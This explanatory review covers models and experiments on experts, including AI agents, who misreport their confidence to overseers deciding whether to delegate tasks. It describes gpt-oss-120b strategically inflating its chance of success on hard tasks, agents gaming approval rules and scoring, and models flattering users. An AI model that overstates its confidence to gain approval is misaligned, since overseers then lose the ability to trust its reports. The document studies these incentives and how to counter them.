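| 50% | 40% | 57% |
| 75% | 25% | 80% |
| 90% | 12% | 92% |

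Honesty can make up for a good deal of missing ability, and ability can make up for missing honesty, though in the second case the overseer gains less from the report. If half of the tasks are easy and half of the experts are honest, the index is 2 and she delegates after every high report. Over 100 tasks she gets 550, compared with 500 if she worked alone and 650 if every expert were honest, so the strategic half of the experts reduces her gain over working alone by two thirds.

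### Four trust regions

The trust index determines what can happen on the last task. Below 4/3, the overseer distrusts the expert and does the task herself whatever he reports. At 4/3 or above, conditional trust is stable, meaning that she delegates after a high report and does the task herself after a low one, while every strategic expert reports high. At exactly 4/3, she is indifferent after a high report and may delegate with any probability, which lets her partly forgive an earlier failure.

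Blind trust, in which she delegates after either report, is possible in part of the region of conditional trust. It requires that the task often be easy when the report is low. Honest experts never send a low report about an easy task, so blind trust becomes harder to justify as honesty becomes more common, as the table shows. Since both reports win the task, a strategic expert also has no reason to prefer either, and blind trust is possible only if he happens to mix them in a way that keeps delegation worthwhile after a low report.

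### Why strategic experts never report honestly

Suppose that strategic experts also told the truth. A high report would then mean that the task was easy. Easy tasks still fail one time in ten, so the overseer would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck. A strategic expert with a hard task could therefore report high and collect the fee, and failing would not expose his lie.

An expert who truthfully gives a low report would lose the fee and also seem less able. Suppose that half of all experts are able, and that able experts find 80 per cent of tasks easy while the others find 20 per cent easy. A truthful low report shows that the expert finds the task hard, which lowers the overseer's estimate of the probability that he is able from 0.5 to 0.2. A false high report raises it to 0.8, even if he then fails.

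*The Confidence Game* proves that strategic experts do not report honestly on either of two successive tasks. For the first task, the proof assumes that the overseer and the expert never settle on one stable way of handling the second task when another would leave both better off. Without this assumption, the expert can report honestly on the first task, but only if both possible reports are worth exactly the same to the expert.

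The argument also depends on easy tasks failing sometimes. If they never did, a failure after a high report would prove that the expert had bluffed, and an expert who valued future work enough could have reason to be honest until his last task. Backus and Little's difficulty check similarly depends on certainty that nobody could have solved the task.

### When do experts inflate their confidence?

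On the first of two tasks, a strategic expert has to weigh the fee for that task against the fee for the second. If abilities are as just described and 70 per cent of experts are honest, the index is 3.3. The overseer delegates only after high reports. If every strategic expert reports high on every task, a single failure lowers the index to 0.84 and the expert loses the next task. A low report guarantees him the next task, because the overseer expects only honest experts to report low.

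An expert who bluffs on a hard task collects the current fee but has a 0.8 chance of failing and losing the next one. He therefore bluffs on every hard task if the current fee is worth more to him than 0.8 times the next fee.

If he values the future more than that, always inflating no longer pays. But he cannot stop either, because the overseer would go back to excusing failures and bluffing would again cost nothing. In equilibrium he inflates 39 per cent of his hard tasks. At that rate, a failure lowers the index to exactly 4/3, and the overseer is indifferent about giving him another chance. If the present fee is worth half as much to him as the next, she gives him one with probability 0.375. Measured in units of the next fee, a bluff then brings him

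0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 1,

the same as a low report.

The expert would not bluff less if he were more patient, because the 39 per cent rate depends on the overseer's beliefs, and his patience affects only how often she forgives him. He bluffs more when she trusts experts more, because she then blames more failures on luck. By the same formula, he bluffs on 27 per cent of hard tasks if 60 per cent of experts are honest, and on 63 per cent if 80 per cent are. At about 87 per cent or above, his reputation survives a failure, so he bluffs on every hard task however much he values the future.

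The relation between trust and bluffing changes when the overseer is more doubtful of the expert's honesty. A low report then also puts his next job at risk, because it reveals that the task was hard and she is less sure that an honest expert sent it. If only half of experts are honest, a patient strategic expert inflates his report on 45 per cent of hard tasks, which is more than he would if 60 per cent were honest.

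With other parameter values, an expert who sends a high report can lose the next job even if he succeeds at this one. Honest experts send fewer high reports than strategic ones, so a high report lowers the overseer's trust in him. In that case, he inflates his report on every hard task only if the current fee is worth more to him than the next one.

### When do experts understate their confidence?

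An expert who expects to fail can avoid failing by getting the overseer to turn him down. *The Confidence Game* presents this as a motive to under-report. In equilibrium, though, if the overseer delegates only after high reports, an expert who reports low to avoid a hard task is telling the truth. He doesn't call an easy task hard, because he would lose a fee and a likely success.

A strategic expert under-reports his confidence only if the overseer treats low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest experts make this difficult because they report every easy task as easy. Strategic experts can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones, so the probability that an expert is honest must be below one half. This limit holds whatever the fee or the value of the task.

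In one of the paper's numerical cases, only 15 per cent of experts are honest, and experts on average find 86 per cent of tasks easy. They succeed at easy tasks with probability 0.8 and at hard ones with probability 0.2, and the overseer delegates only if the chance of success is at least 0.725. Strategic experts call every easy task hard and 30 per cent of hard tasks easy. The chance of success is then 0.67 when an expert calls the task easy and 0.725 when the expert calls it hard. The overseer never delegates a task that the expert calls easy, but delegates five in six of those called hard.

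An expert who wants an easy task says it is hard, because the overseer gives tasks to experts who say that. An expert with a hard task sometimes says it is easy, because he wants the overseer to turn him down. She then never sees him fail, and since most experts who call a task easy are honest, she still trusts him with the next one.

Under-reporting of this kind can occur whether the expert cares more about the current fee or the next one, but the theory does not show that it is likely. In the numerical case, the same beliefs also support an equilibrium in which strategic experts report high on every task. The paper's experiments with a language model found almost no under-reporting.

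In the more ordinary kind of false modesty, an expert calls a feasible task too hard so that nobody can test him. This is easier to explain when he loses no fee by declining. *The Confidence Game* cites a model by Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis in which an expert's payoff depends entirely on his reputation. His audience learns less about him when he advises against acting, so he gives that advice too often.

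### Experts who avoid being tested

Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an expert who withholds useful detail. The example is a health official early in the COVID-19 pandemic, who can recommend an action to everyone or only to people who meet some condition. The condition helps to predict whether the action is right only if the official is competent, and neither he nor the overseer knows whether he is. The overseer can judge his competence from the result only if his advice is conditional.

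Suppose that half of experts are competent. Simple advice is right half the time. In one version of the model, conditional advice is right 90 per cent of the time from a competent expert and 50 per cent from an incompetent one, for an average of 70 per cent. The expert's reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.64 if his conditional advice proves right and falls to 0.17 if it proves wrong. His reputation stays at 0.5 on average, so an expert whose payoff is proportional to his reputation loses nothing on average by giving conditional advice, and he always gives this better advice.

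The expert is cautious only if his payoff is concave in reputation, meaning that a loss of reputation hurts him more than an equal gain helps. If he values reputation in proportion to its square root, he gives simple advice once a perfect reputation is worth more than about 8.6 times as much to him as a correct decision.

The risk of losing his job can make him cautious at much lower stakes. Suppose he keeps his job only if his reputation does not fall below its starting level of 0.5. Simple advice then guarantees the job, while conditional advice loses it 30 per cent of the time. He gives simple advice if the job is worth more than two thirds of a correct decision. The overseer can get the detail from him by ensuring that his advice doesn't affect whether he stays, either by making the job safe even after an error or by making clear that it will end in any case.

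The result is less clear if the expert knows his own competence. Davies finds that either all experts give conditional advice or, when the job is valuable enough, no equilibrium exists. But in his calculation, the overseer's beliefs change with how often the expert chooses to give each kind of advice, even though she cannot observe that choice. If her beliefs are held fixed, as is usual, it can also be stable for all experts to give simple advice, if she takes unexpected conditional advice as a sign of incompetence. Backus and Little rejected a similarly harsh belief about wrong answers.

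Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, ask why senior experts often play safe. Their expert privately estimates the chance that a risky option will succeed, then recommends either that option or a safe one. Safe advice leaves his reputation unchanged, by assumption. If the overseer tries the risky option, everyone sees the result. He recommends it if its chance of success is at least

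loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus + loss from failure),

where the gain and the loss are changes in what his reputation is worth to him, and the bonus is any extra payment for success. If a success would add 0.1 and a failure would take away 0.3, the cut-off is 0.75. A bonus of 0.2 lowers it to 0.5.

The prediction that senior experts are more cautious depends on an assumption about relative diagnosticity, which is that as an expert's reputation rises, the reputation he would lose by failing grows relative to what he would gain by succeeding. A celebrated expert who could gain only 0.05 and lose 0.45 would require a 90 per cent chance of success. If successes instead became more revealing as reputation rose, the most respected experts could take the most risks. The prediction depends on relative diagnosticity alone because the probability that the overseer acts cancels out of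 Lukyanov and Vlasova's formula. It is therefore unaffected by their other point, that overseers more often act on the advice of respected experts, which makes those experts' failures more visible.

The formula also treats the reputations that follow success and failure as fixed, although they depend on which projects experts recommend. If the expert's payoff were proportional to his reputation and he received no bonus, Bayes' rule implies that recommending a risky project would be worthwhile only if it were more likely to succeed than the average recommended project. The weakest recommended project is always below that average, so experts would stop recommending it. That would raise the average and rule out the next weakest project, and so on until nobody recommended a risky one. The model therefore needs a bonus, or something else that offsets this effect, for experts to recommend risky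 projects.

*Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) presents a second model, in which the expert is cautious because of ordinary aversion to income risk. He has a favourable assessment of a project, and the client cannot go ahead without his certificate. Neither of them knows how able he is. He also does routine work, where his pay depends on his reputation, and this income continues if he withholds the certificate. Completing the project would make his future pay uncertain without changing its average, and he dislikes that uncertainty. If he didn't mind it, he would release every certificate that a client was willing to act on.

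The project's success also depends on the client's effort. Suppose that half of experts are able, and that able experts assess projects correctly 90 per cent of the time and other experts 60 per cent. A success raises the expert's reputation from 0.5 to 0.6, however hard the client works. A failure lowers it to 0.44 if the client's effort gives a sound project a 50 per cent chance of success, but to 0.29 if it gives a 90 per cent chance, because poor execution is then a less plausible explanation for the failure.

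Making effort easier for clients can therefore lead the expert to withhold his advice permanently. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove this for a range of cases but do not claim it is the usual outcome. Lowering the fixed cost of starting a project, which leaves effort unchanged, never reduces the supply of advice. A plausible excuse for failure thus makes this expert willing to recommend a good project, whereas in *The Confidence Game* it lets strategic experts overclaim.

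### Why do Backus and Little's experts overclaim instead?

In Backus and Little's model, experts overclaim because an overseer who expects honesty treats an admission of ignorance as evidence against them. But in the three models of cautious advice, holding back does not change an expert's reputation.

Davies attributes the contrast with his own model to different definitions of competence. For Backus and Little, competence includes knowing whether an answer can be found. In Davies's main model, a competent expert can always offer a useful condition, but no expert knows whether he is competent. An expert's choice of simple advice therefore cannot reveal anything about his ability.

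How an expert's payoff depends on reputation also matters. In Davies's model, experts would not be cautious if their payoff were proportional to their reputation, as it is for Backus and Little's experts. But making Backus and Little's experts risk-averse would not stop them from guessing when answers are checked, because an uninformed expert who guesses wrong ends up with the same reputation as one who admits ignorance.

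Under difficulty checking, an incompetent expert does have something to lose, and risk aversion can make him honest. In the running example, if everyone else is honest, guessing brings him an average reputation of 0.4, against 0.3 for admitting ignorance. If he valued reputation by its square root, guessing would still be worth 0.4, but admitting ignorance would be worth 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. He would then admit ignorance, and full honesty would be stable even though he had almost no stake in the decision.

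## Can scoring the report make it truthful?

In *The Confidence Game*, strategic experts overclaim because their fee does not depend on whether their stated confidence was accurate. An overseer who can reward accuracy can instead use a proper scoring rule, which pays an expert the most on average when he states the probability he believes. Such a rule works well on its own, but it stops working when the overseer also uses the stated probability to decide who gets the task. She can still choose the right experts if she knows how much they want the task.

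### The quadratic score

Suppose the expert states a probability r that he will succeed at a task. The overseer later records the outcome as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and charges him the square of the difference between the outcome and r. This is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. If his true chance of success is p, he expects to pay

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

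His report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only if r = p. An expert with a 0.7 chance of success expects a penalty of 0.21 if he reports 0.7, 0.25 if he reports 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 if he claims to be certain of success. For the same reason, the overseer in Backus and Little's model sets the strictness of regulation equal to the probability she assigns to harm.

Many other scoring rules have this property. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises the expert more steeply the less probability he gave to what happened. A rule is strictly proper if only a truthful report minimises his expected penalty.

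### Adding a reward for approval

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an AI agent that reports its chance of success to an overseer, who then decides whether it may act without human review. The agent's training rewards it both for accuracy and for getting permission. With the agent as the expert, his payoff under the quadratic score is

v × q(r) − w × (r − p)²,

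where q(r) is the probability that the overseer approves a report of r, v is the value of approval to him, and w is the weight he puts on accuracy. Only the ratio v/w affects his choice. It measures the value of approval in units of squared error, and in the examples below it is 0.04.

Suppose the overseer approves each report with a probability equal to the report. An expert who overstates his chance by d gains 0.04d from the higher probability of approval and loses d² in accuracy. The gain exceeds the loss when the overstatement is small, and he does best by overstating by 0.02.

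Lovén and Tarkoma prove that approval rules which respond to the report generally break truthfulness in this way. Their theorem assumes that the scoring rule is strictly proper and that the expected loss curves smoothly around the truth, so that tiny misreports cost almost nothing. It also assumes that a positive share of experts could raise their probability of approval by misreporting, and that for a positive share of these the probability of approval is rising or falling at the truthful report. Under these conditions, no pattern of reporting can be both truthful for almost every expert and in the experts' own interest, however little they value approval. (The formal conditions also rule out a straight-line approval rule, but the proof of this part doesn't need that.) If v/w is small, the expert's best report under the quadratic score is approximately

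p + (v/2w) × q′(p),

where q′(p) is the slope of the approval rule at the truthful report. Lovén and Tarkoma credit the core of the theorem to earlier work, including Craig Boutilier's on experts who care about the decisions their forecasts lead to.

Lovén and Tarkoma add the condition that an inflated report looks the same as an honest one from a more confident expert, because an overseer who could tell them apart might punish the expert for inflating. The overseer can detect exaggeration from outcomes, but only slowly, and an overstatement half as large takes about four times as many outcomes to detect.

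With the straight-line rule, the exaggeration does little harm because everyone overstates by the same 0.02, except at the very top of the scale, and the overseer can subtract it. But the rule is bad at choosing experts. With the payoffs from the previous section, the overseer wants to approve only experts with a chance of at least 0.6. If the experts' chances range evenly from 0 to 1, she earns about 531 over 100 tasks with the straight-line rule, compared with 500 if she works alone and 580 if she approves exactly the experts she wants.

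Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer's best rule is never a straight line if experts fall on both sides of her cut-off and do not value approval too highly. Under her best rule, some experts always have a reason to misreport.

### Setting the bar above the cut-off

The overseer could instead approve every report at or above a fixed bar. The theorem about smooth rules doesn't apply directly here, because the probability of approval jumps at the bar. An expert below the bar can claim to be exactly at it. He then gains approval, which is worth 0.04 to him, and loses the square of the overstatement, so he will overstate by up to 0.2.

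If the overseer sets the bar at 0.6, every expert with a chance of at least 0.4 claims to meet it, and she gets 560 over 100 tasks. If she sets it at 0.8, only the experts she wants claim to meet it.

| True chance of success | Cost of claiming 0.8 | What the expert reports | Does the overseer approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.8 | Yes |
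| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Does not arise | 0.9 | Yes |

An expert whose true chance is exactly 0.6 is indifferent. The overseer gets the full 580, the same as if she could see every expert's true chance, even though everyone between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerates. This agrees with Lovén and Tarkoma's formula for the quadratic score, which sets the bar at the cut-off plus √(v/w), or 0.6 + 0.2.

For other strictly proper scores, the overseer should set the bar at the report where an expert exactly at the cut-off would lose as much in accuracy score by exaggerating as he would gain from approval. Under the logarithmic score, with approval worth 0.04 in that score's units, the bar would be about 0.73. The overseer does not need to know how many experts are good, whereas in Backus and Little's model she must know the share of competent experts to interpret a report.

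A sudden jump from refusal to approval isn't necessary. The overseer could approve nobody who reports 0.6 or less, everyone who reports at least 0.8, and those in between with probability (r − 0.6)²/0.04. A report of 0.7 would then succeed a quarter of the time. In units of squared error, an expert who reports r in this range gets

(r − 0.6)² − (r − p)² = (p − 0.6)(2r − p − 0.6).

If p is above 0.6, this increases with r, so he reports 0.8 (or the truth if his chance is higher). If p is below 0.6, it is negative, so he does better to tell the truth and accept refusal. A straight line rising from zero at 0.7 to certainty at 0.8 also works, but no shallower rule does. Lovén and Tarkoma find that the loss from a slightly shallower rule is tiny, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

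The exaggeration matters if anyone else relies on the number. If experts' chances of success are spread evenly, those who report 0.8 succeed only 70 per cent of the time on average. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score, which a clinician may read as a real probability even though its main purpose was to get a system approved. Averaging many forecasts does not remove the exaggeration, and it distorts premiums that an insurer bases on the report.

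The overseer could restore truthfulness by lowering the bar for approval to 0.6 and charging the expert 0.04 whenever she approves him. Approval would then bring him no net gain, so he would have no reason to exaggerate. She would approve the same experts as before, so her only gain would be a truthful report. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that an AI agent with no money, whose rewards were fixed during training, cannot pay such a charge.

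### When does the bar fail?

The solution depends on the overseer knowing v/w, which is set by the expert's training, not by her. Suppose she sets the bar at 0.8 but v/w is actually 0.09. Experts will overstate by up to 0.3, and she will approve everyone with a chance of at least 0.5. If v/w is only 0.01, she will refuse good experts with chances between 0.6 and 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that developers could make approval less rewarding relative to accuracy, which would reduce the exaggeration and bring the bar closer to the cut-off.

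No bar can exclude all experts below the cut-off if they value approval too highly. With a cut-off of 0.6, the most that approval can be worth is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If approval is worth 0.25, experts overstate by up to 0.5, so even a bar of 1 admits everyone with a chance of at least 0.5. Lovén and Tarkoma propose a lottery in which the overseer approves only 64 per cent of the experts who report 1. This lowers the expected value of approval to 0.16, so only experts at or above the cut-off report 1.

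The lottery selects the right experts but refuses 36 per cent of them. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that it is the best rule among those that never approve an expert below the cut-off, and leave open whether a more lenient rule could do better. In this example, approving everyone who reports 1 does better, bringing the overseer 575 over 100 tasks against 551 for the lottery, because the extra experts she admits are only slightly below her cut-off.

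Scoring also requires outcomes for the tasks the overseer refuses. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the expert bears the scoring loss whether or not she approves him. Developers can get these outcomes in training by running every task. But an overseer who does the refused tasks herself never sees how the expert would have done on them. If she scored only the tasks she approved, an expert with a 0.9 chance of success would expect to lose 0.09 even with an honest report, more than the 0.04 that approval is worth. He would report a low number to avoid being scored, and only experts with a chance above about 0.96 would seek approval.

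The model is also limited to a single report about a single task that either succeeds or fails, and it assumes the expert knows his chance of success exactly. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that repeated dealings might partly restore honesty if the overseer could threaten to withdraw an agent's permission to act, but they don't model this.

### Grading answers and abstentions

Most tests of language models do not ask for a probability. The model either answers a question or says "I don't know", and the grader usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods. An abstention always scores zero, while an answer with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. Their proof assumes only that some answer is right, so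 whatever the model believes, there is at least one possible answer with a higher expected score than abstaining.

Backus and Little's experts guess under answer checking for much the same reason, since a wrong guess costs them no more than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses language models to grade replies to real users, and it may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

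The remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, a model that is right with probability c expects c − (1 − c)L from answering. Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes this

(c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is above t. The overseer can therefore choose any confidence threshold t by choosing the penalty.

| Answer only above | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
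|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) Deducting points for errors is equivalent to giving partial credit for abstaining. If errors score zero and "I don't know" scores 0.75, a model again does best to answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident.

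Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly, 20.8 per cent wrongly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1, it would score −56 per 100 questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

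Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it abstains whenever its confidence is below the stated threshold. An evaluator can test for this by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

This grading is closely related to the quadratic score. Suppose the evaluator gives credit of t for abstaining and draws t evenly from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever t is below some number r. If its chance of being right is p, its average score is

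½ + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2.

The model does best by choosing r = p, and any other choice loses it exactly half as much as the same misreport would under the quadratic score.

Penalties share the quadratic score's weakness. Suppose the model gains an extra 0.4 points whenever it answers, perhaps because its training also rewards it for pleasing users, who prefer answers. With a penalty of 3, it will answer whenever it is more than 65 per cent confident. To bring the threshold back to 75 per cent, the evaluator would have to raise the penalty to 4.6. The evaluator must therefore know the size of the extra reward, just as the overseer must know the value of approval with the quadratic score.

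Stating a penalty does not guarantee that a model will respond to it correctly. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, with the grading rule written into each question. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. The formula determines which behaviour scores highest, but a model may misjudge its own confidence or have had little training under such penalties.

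Even so, the grading rule can influence which methods developers adopt. In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, the method raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

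### The expert's own chance of success

Under all these rules, the expert reports how likely he is to be right or to succeed, which does not tell the overseer whether someone else could do the task. In the chemical example, suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points and the expert cares only about his score. All 80 uninformed experts say "I don't know", because guessing between two equally likely answers has an expected score of −1. If the overseer asks for a probability of harm instead, they all truthfully say 0.5. Either way, the 30 competent experts with unsolvable tasks give the same report as the 50 incompetent ones, so she still cannot tell whether to look for a better expert.

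The overseer could also ask how likely it is that the task was solvable, and score the answer separately. An expert who cared only about the score would say 0 if he was competent and had found nothing, and 0.4 if he was incompetent. But saying 0.4 would reveal his incompetence, so reputation would distort this report just as approval distorts a report of confidence. If everyone else were honest, an incompetent expert who said 0 would gain 0.6 in expected reputation and lose only 0.16 in expected score. To keep him honest, the score would have to matter to him at least 3.75 times as much as his reputation. The overseer also cannot calculate the score unless she later learns whether the task was solvable, and the outcome of the expert's attempt does not settle that.

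## How do language models report tasks they cannot do?

When a language model claims that it can do a task and then fails, either it didn't recognise that the task was beyond it, or it did and reported otherwise. The theory in the earlier sections mostly covers the second case, because it assumes that experts know what they don't know. Experiments with language models need to distinguish the two cases, but only some can.

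### What stands in for reputation and competence?

Language models have no careers, but developers and users reward some reports more than others. During training, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model towards responses that score well. They then decide which versions to release, often by comparing test results, and users decide which model to keep using. Training scores, release decisions and continued use can each act as an incentive in the way reputation does for human experts. *The Confidence Game* relies on continued use, since its agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task. A model can acquire such an aim without anyone designing it, and the paper cites research in which training on human ratings led models to flatter and manipulate users.

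For language models, competence means the ability to do a given kind of task. The competent share is then the overseer's probability, before any report, that her model has this ability. She might estimate this probability from the model's results on a test of similar tasks.

The theory of reputation describes users and developers choosing between models better than it describes training under a fixed scoring rule. Mixed strategies depend on an overseer who interprets "I don't know" according to which experts say it, but a fixed rule gives every such answer zero points regardless.

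Copies of one model also differ from a pool of experts because they all have the same abilities, whereas a hundred scientists may include only 50 competent ones. With copies, the competent share is therefore the probability the overseer assigns to the model being competent. Whatever she learns from one copy applies to all the others, but if the model's abilities are uneven, she may still learn little about how it will do on a different kind of task.

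The largest gap is that a language model, unlike Backus and Little's competent expert, may lack the information to judge whether it is competent or whether the task is solvable. Researchers can show that the model had this information only if they put it in the prompt or it appears in the model's own work.

### When the prompt states the chance of success

In the main experiment in *The Confidence Game*, the prompt states whether the task is easy or hard. The researchers tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt describes the delegation game and casts the model as an AI agent in the first of two rounds. The agent's chance of success is 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. The payoffs have the same proportions as in the earlier delegation example (10 for a completed task, 5 for the user's own effort and 1 for the fee), so the cut-off for delegating is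 again a 0.6 chance of success.

The model then reports one of these two numbers to the user. Before reporting, it has to predict in writing the fee for this round and the next for each number it could report.

The prompt also states what the user believes about the agent. The researchers combined five probabilities that the agent is honest, from 0.1 to 0.9, with five probabilities that it is able and four weights on the current fee relative to the next one. They presented an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times in each of these 100 settings, and 3,999 of the 4,000 responses were usable.

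On hard tasks, the model reported the high chance of success 56 per cent of the time. The rate was at least 50 per cent in 75 of the 100 settings and peaked at 90 per cent. On easy tasks, the model reported the high chance 98 per cent of the time, so it almost never understated its confidence.

The model did not make these false claims out of ignorance, and the prompt partly explains them. It told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its total payoff. The experiment therefore measures how the model responds to an incentive in the prompt, but does not show that a model would adopt such an aim by itself.

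The rate of false claims also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 62 to 86 per cent of hard tasks across four other versions. Spelling out how a report would affect the next round lowered the rate by about 13 percentage points. The researchers excluded a sixth version, which did not explain what the user wanted, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth. In a smaller run of 20 settings, the model made false claims 11 percentage points less often when cast as a less able agent.

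### Where the model departs from the theory

With these payoffs, a strategic agent that would lose the next task after one failure should bluff on every hard task only if the weight on the current fee is above 46 per cent. The table compares the theory's predictions with the model's average rate of false claims on hard tasks, in per cent.

| Effect of one failure | | Weight on current fee: 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
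|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user still trusts the agent | Theory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Model | 55 | 64 | 58 | 75 |
| The agent loses the next task | Theory | 57 | 57 | 57 | 100 |
| | Model | 57 | 59 | 53 | 69 |
| None, because the user distrusts the agent from the start | Model | 38 | 50 | 46 | 53 |

When bluffing carried no risk, the model bluffed less often than the theory predicts. Its bluffing rate also jumped at the highest weight, whether or not a failure could have damaged its reputation. The close match in the fourth row arises partly because averaging hides differences between individual combinations of beliefs. Below the threshold, the predicted rates for these combinations range from 14 to 93 per cent, while the model's rates range only from 52 to 62 per cent.

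The payoffs that the model wrote down suggest that it went wrong by misjudging the user. When its figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95 per cent of the time. But in settings where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the probability at 68 per cent on average. Where she would also delegate the next task whatever happened, it expected only 44 per cent of the next fee. The theory's decision rule reproduced the unexplained jump when the researchers used the model's own expectations about the next round. This does not prove that the expectations caused the reports, because the model wrote both in a single response.

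### What do the false reports cost?

The researchers used the measured rates to calculate how much the user loses. They defined the gains from delegation as what she would earn with a completely honest agent minus what she earns by working alone. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68 per cent of these gains across the settings.

A sophisticated user knows how often the agent bluffs and allows for it, but this recovers only 29 per cent of the loss. The other 71 per cent comes from lost information, because when hard and easy tasks get the same report she cannot tell them apart, however well she understands the agent. This share rises from 59 per cent when a tenth of agents are honest to 95 per cent when nine tenths are. With that many honest agents, she does best to delegate after a high report anyway, so knowing about the bluffs rarely changes what she does.

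Those figures assume that some agents are honest. If all of them are strategic, the naive user's loss depends heavily on how many are able. Less able agents find only 20 tasks in 100 easy. If they reported honestly, she would delegate those 20 and gain 50 compared with working alone. At the measured rate of bluffing, she also delegates about 45 hard tasks, loses 4.5 on each, and ends up 152 worse off than working alone. In the second round, where strategic agents claim high confidence on every task, she ends up 310 worse off. Averaged over both rounds, the difference between her result and the result under honest reporting is 562 per cent of the 50 she would have gained.

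Able agents find 80 of every 100 tasks easy, and the same calculation gives a loss of 36 per cent. The naive user does better than she would alone only if more than 64 per cent of the strategic agents are able. Above 73 per cent, she also does better than a user who knows how often agents bluff but underestimates their ability, because that user turns down too much good work.

The 64 per cent threshold rests partly on an assumption, because the researchers measured reports only in the first round and took the second round from the theory. About two thirds of the naive user's 68 per cent loss comes from the second round. If only the first round counts, the threshold falls to about 51 per cent. The calculation also somewhat overstates the loss because it assumes that less able agents bluff as often as the able agent, although they bluffed less in tests.

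### How well do models judge their own chances?

Outside an experiment, nobody can tell a model its true chance of success. A second test in *The Confidence Game* required the same model to estimate that chance on multiple-choice mathematics questions with up to ten options each. The model answered every question twice and stated its confidence each time, first in response to an ordinary prompt and then in the first round of the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

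| | Ordinary prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence in right answers compared with wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Right answers among those given with at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Even with the ordinary prompt, which offered no fee, the model overstated its accuracy by almost 10 points. The overstatement looks like misjudgement, although training that rewards confident answers could also produce it.

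The game doubled overconfidence, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence, and the rest came from a fall in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, which is more serious for a user. More than half of the reports in the game expressed complete certainty.

The model's ordinary answers also give a rough measure of what it believed before it had a reason to exaggerate. When it had first stated a confidence below 60 per cent, it raised that to at least 60 per cent in the game on 65 per cent of questions. This is close to the 62 per cent of hard tasks on which it had made false claims when a similar prompt stated its true chance of success. The similarity suggests that the model also exaggerates when it has to judge its chances for itself. Some of the 65 per cent may be random variation,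 though, because a model can state different levels of confidence when it answers the same question twice.

Models that carry out longer tasks also seem overconfident. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jean Kaddour and others which found that AI agents can overestimate their chances of eventually succeeding.

### Do agents recognise impossible tasks?

A model's confidence in its own answer is about whether that model can do the task. Other experiments test whether models notice when a task is impossible for anyone under the given conditions. These experiments use agents, which are language models that work through tools such as a command line or a payment system.

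In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three leading models complete each task, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used, to make the task impossible. Human reviewers confirmed that about 94 per cent of a sample of these altered tasks were impossible. The researchers then instructed nine models to judge whether each of 1,036 such tasks was feasible before starting it, and to stop if it was not.

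GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, did best of the nine models but still wrongly went ahead on 23.5 per cent of the tasks on average across four sets. The small model Qwen3.5-9B did worst, going ahead on 73.9 per cent. Models went ahead most often in simulated customer service for shops and airlines, where one continued with 99 per cent of the impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the long chains of tool use in these conversations make a missing tool harder to notice.

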